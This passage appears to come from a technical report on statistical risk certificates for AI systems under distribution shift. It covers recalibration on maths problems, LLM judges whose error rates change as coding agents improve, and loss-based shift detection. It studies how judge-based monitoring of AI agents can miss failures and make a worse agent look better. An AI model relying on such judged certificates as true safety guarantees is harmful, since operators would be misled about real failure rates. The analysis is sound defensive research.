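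Recalibrating on 300 labelled Omni-MATH problems brought wrong submissions back below the limit, but it also withheld many correct answers. For the larger model at the lower token limit, it cut wrong submissions from 30.3% to 5.8% and correct ones from 29.3% to 16.7%. About a quarter of the answers the model still submitted were wrong, compared with half before filtering.

The new calibration restores only an average guarantee. The measured rate of wrong submissions was within the risk limit in 28 of 36 combinations of model, token limit and risk limit. Over 2,000 random splits of the Omni-MATH problems, the larger model's rate of wrong submissions averaged 6.3% at the lower token limit, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

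### Why an old cutoff can fail on easier problems

A cutoff on a confidence score can fail on new problems even if the score stays calibrated. In an example from Chen and Li, an answer with confidence z is right with probability z. On the old problems, z is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A system that submits answers with z above 0.8 submits 20% of them and gets a tenth of those wrong, so wrong submissions are 2% of all problems. Suppose the new problems are easier, with z spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. The system now submits 40% of its answers and still gets a tenth of those wrong, so wrong submissions double to 4% of all problems. This shift would break a limit on wrong submissions per problem but not a limit on the error rate among submitted answers.

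The paper also bounds how far the old cutoff exceeds its limit on average. The bound is the largest increase, at any cutoff, in the share of problems with a wrong answer that scores below that cutoff. It is never larger than the total variation distance and can be much smaller. Measuring it requires labelled answers to the new problems, which the user could instead use to recalibrate.

The score can also transfer badly. An earlier version used only the surprise of the final boxed answer. All the DAPO test answers were whole numbers, but most Omni-MATH answers were not. In an exploratory test with the larger model, all 23 wrong answers that passed the old cutoff were whole numbers, and 82 of the 84 correct answers that failed it were not whole numbers. Scoring the whole written answer raised the chance that a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one from 63% to 76% on separate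 Omni-MATH problems at the lower token limit.

Chen and Li also tried Learn-then-Test (LTT) to limit the error rate among submitted answers at δ = 0.1. They tested ten cutoffs with a Bonferroni correction and four limits from 10% to 30%. LTT issued 49 of 72 possible certificates on DAPO but only 3 of 72 on Omni-MATH, all three for the 30% limit. The calibration set had 500 problems for DAPO and 300 for Omni-MATH, so part of the difference may come from sample size. In this test, recalibrating with a high-probability guarantee mostly led to refusals.

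### When the agent changes but the judge does not

Many developers ask a language model to judge whether an agent's run succeeded, instead of checking it against a reference answer as they could with a mathematics problem. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) finds that such a judge's error rates can change when the agent changes, even if the judge stays the same.

Li collected the code changes that 35 published configurations of one coding agent proposed for 250 software problems. The problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which automated tests check each solution. Three judges read the problem and the proposed change but didn't see the test results. One of them, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of the changes that failed the tests, depending on the configuration. For the other two, the ranges were 7.5% to 95% and 9.5% to 90%.

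The judges were more likely to miss failures by better agents. On the same problems, they accepted failed changes from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed changes from the other half. Eight configurations of another coding agent showed the same pattern, though on the same 250 problems. These configurations differed in many ways, so the results don't prove that greater ability caused the errors.

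This matters for any certificate that uses judged losses. If f is the true failure rate, a the share of failures that the judge accepts and b the share of successes that it rejects, the judged failure rate is

f(1 − a) + (1 − f)b.

Suppose that for the current version of the refund agent, a is 20%, b is 10%, and the judged failure rate is 20%. Its true failure rate is then about 14%. If a rises to 60% for the next version, b stays at 10%, and that version truly fails 25% of the time, its judged failure rate is only 17.5%. The new version appears better although it fails much more often.

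The shop could run LTT again on judged runs of the new version. The proof would still hold, but only for the judged failure rate, and more runs wouldn't reduce the judge's error. To bound the true failure rate, the shop also needs an upper bound on *a*, the share of true failures the judge misses, for this version. If *a* could be as high as 69%, a certified judged rate of 5% guarantees only that the true rate is at most 0.05/0.31, or about 16%. The certificates of Gan and colleagues for automatic judging have the same weakness for a new agent, because they measured their judge's errors on runs of earlier agents.

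### Reusing the old error rates

A developer might measure a and b on labelled runs of the old version and use them to correct the new version's judged rate. Li tested this on 20 pairs of releases with the three judges. Without the correction, the judged change in success rate differed from the change measured by the tests by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The correction raised this average error to 19.5 points and increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons.

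The correction divides by 1 − a − b, which had medians between 0.19 and 0.38 for the three judges. If a change in the judge's error rates between versions shifts the judged rate by 6 points, dividing by 0.3 turns that shift into an error of 20 points. The division also magnifies sampling error.

A judge may also apply a different standard from the one in the certificate. Li had judges assess customer-service conversations by two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 9 points less often than Claude, as measured by the final state of the database, but the judge GPT-6 Sol rated it 17.8 points higher. The written policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, and Claude broke this rule in every conversation. Many of the judge's rejections cited the rule, which the database check did not test. The judge may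 have been right about the policy, but its verdicts could not certify the rate of correct database changes.

The tests are also imperfect. Another language model reviewed 175 code changes that failed the tests but that at least two judges had accepted, and it disputed the test result for 23% of them. These disputes were no more common for better agents, so they don't seem to explain the pattern, but no human has checked the labels.

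The reliable remedy is to label runs of the new version. Judges that err this much replace few labels. In simulated audits with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts with the best available method narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions only from 14.9 to 14.2 points.

### Detecting a shift through its effect on the task

Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2021) had earlier used losses to detect shifts in robotics, in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. They trained a robot's policy with a proven upper bound on its expected loss. If the losses in new environments were too high to be consistent with that bound, they concluded that the distribution had changed. Their detector ignores changes that don't affect the task, such as a new wall colour that the robot handles well. They tested it on a robot that grasps objects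 and a drone that avoids obstacles.

The refund shop could do the same with its certified 5% limit. If the limit still holds, there is at most a 1.2% chance of three or more unsafe actions in ten new runs, so the shop could treat that result as an alarm. The original certificate may be false, which can raise the chance of a false alarm by as much as δ. Ten runs reliably reveal only large changes. The alarm has a 95% chance of going off if the unsafe rate has risen to 50%, but only an 18% chance if it has risen to 15%.

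Such a detector is reliable only if its losses are accurate. With judged losses, it would have failed to flag the new refund agent in the earlier example, because the judged failure rate fell while the true failure rate rose.

### Results by kind of shift

| What changed | Result with the old rule | Correction | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, tools and task difficulty | Run-level cutoff held in four tests and failed in one (22.9% against 8%) | Similarity weights | 5.5% in the failed test, with 86% interventions |
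| Mathematics problems | Smaller model's cutoff failed (9.8% and 12.8% against 6.5%) | New labels and a new cutoff | 3.7% and 5.8%, with fewer correct answers |
| Agent version, same judge | Judged change between versions wrong by 3.8 points on average | Old version's judge error rates | Wrong by 19.5 points on average |
| Same judge, asked again later | 9% to 14% of verdicts on the same code changes differed | None tested | Not known |

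The last row comes from a check in which Li asked the three judges again about 100 old code changes. Ordinary randomness in the judges' answers may explain some of the differences.

None of these experiments set separate limits for several risks. ToolChain-CRC combines all failures into one loss. An 8% limit on that loss keeps each kind of accepted failure within 8%, but a user can't allow 5% for one kind and 20% for another. The method also doesn't limit the cost of interventions.

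A correction that brings one risk back within its limit can push another over its own. If the refund shop had to hand 86% of requests to staff at $9 each, the average cost would be about $7.80, above its $6 limit, even if the agent's own work were free. In the mathematics test with the higher token limit, a second limit of 50% on unanswered problems would have held on DAPO, where the smaller model left 36% unanswered. On Omni-MATH, neither cutoff would have met both limits, because the old one allowed too many wrong answers and left 57% of problems unanswered, while the new one brought wrong answers within their limit but left 70% unanswered.
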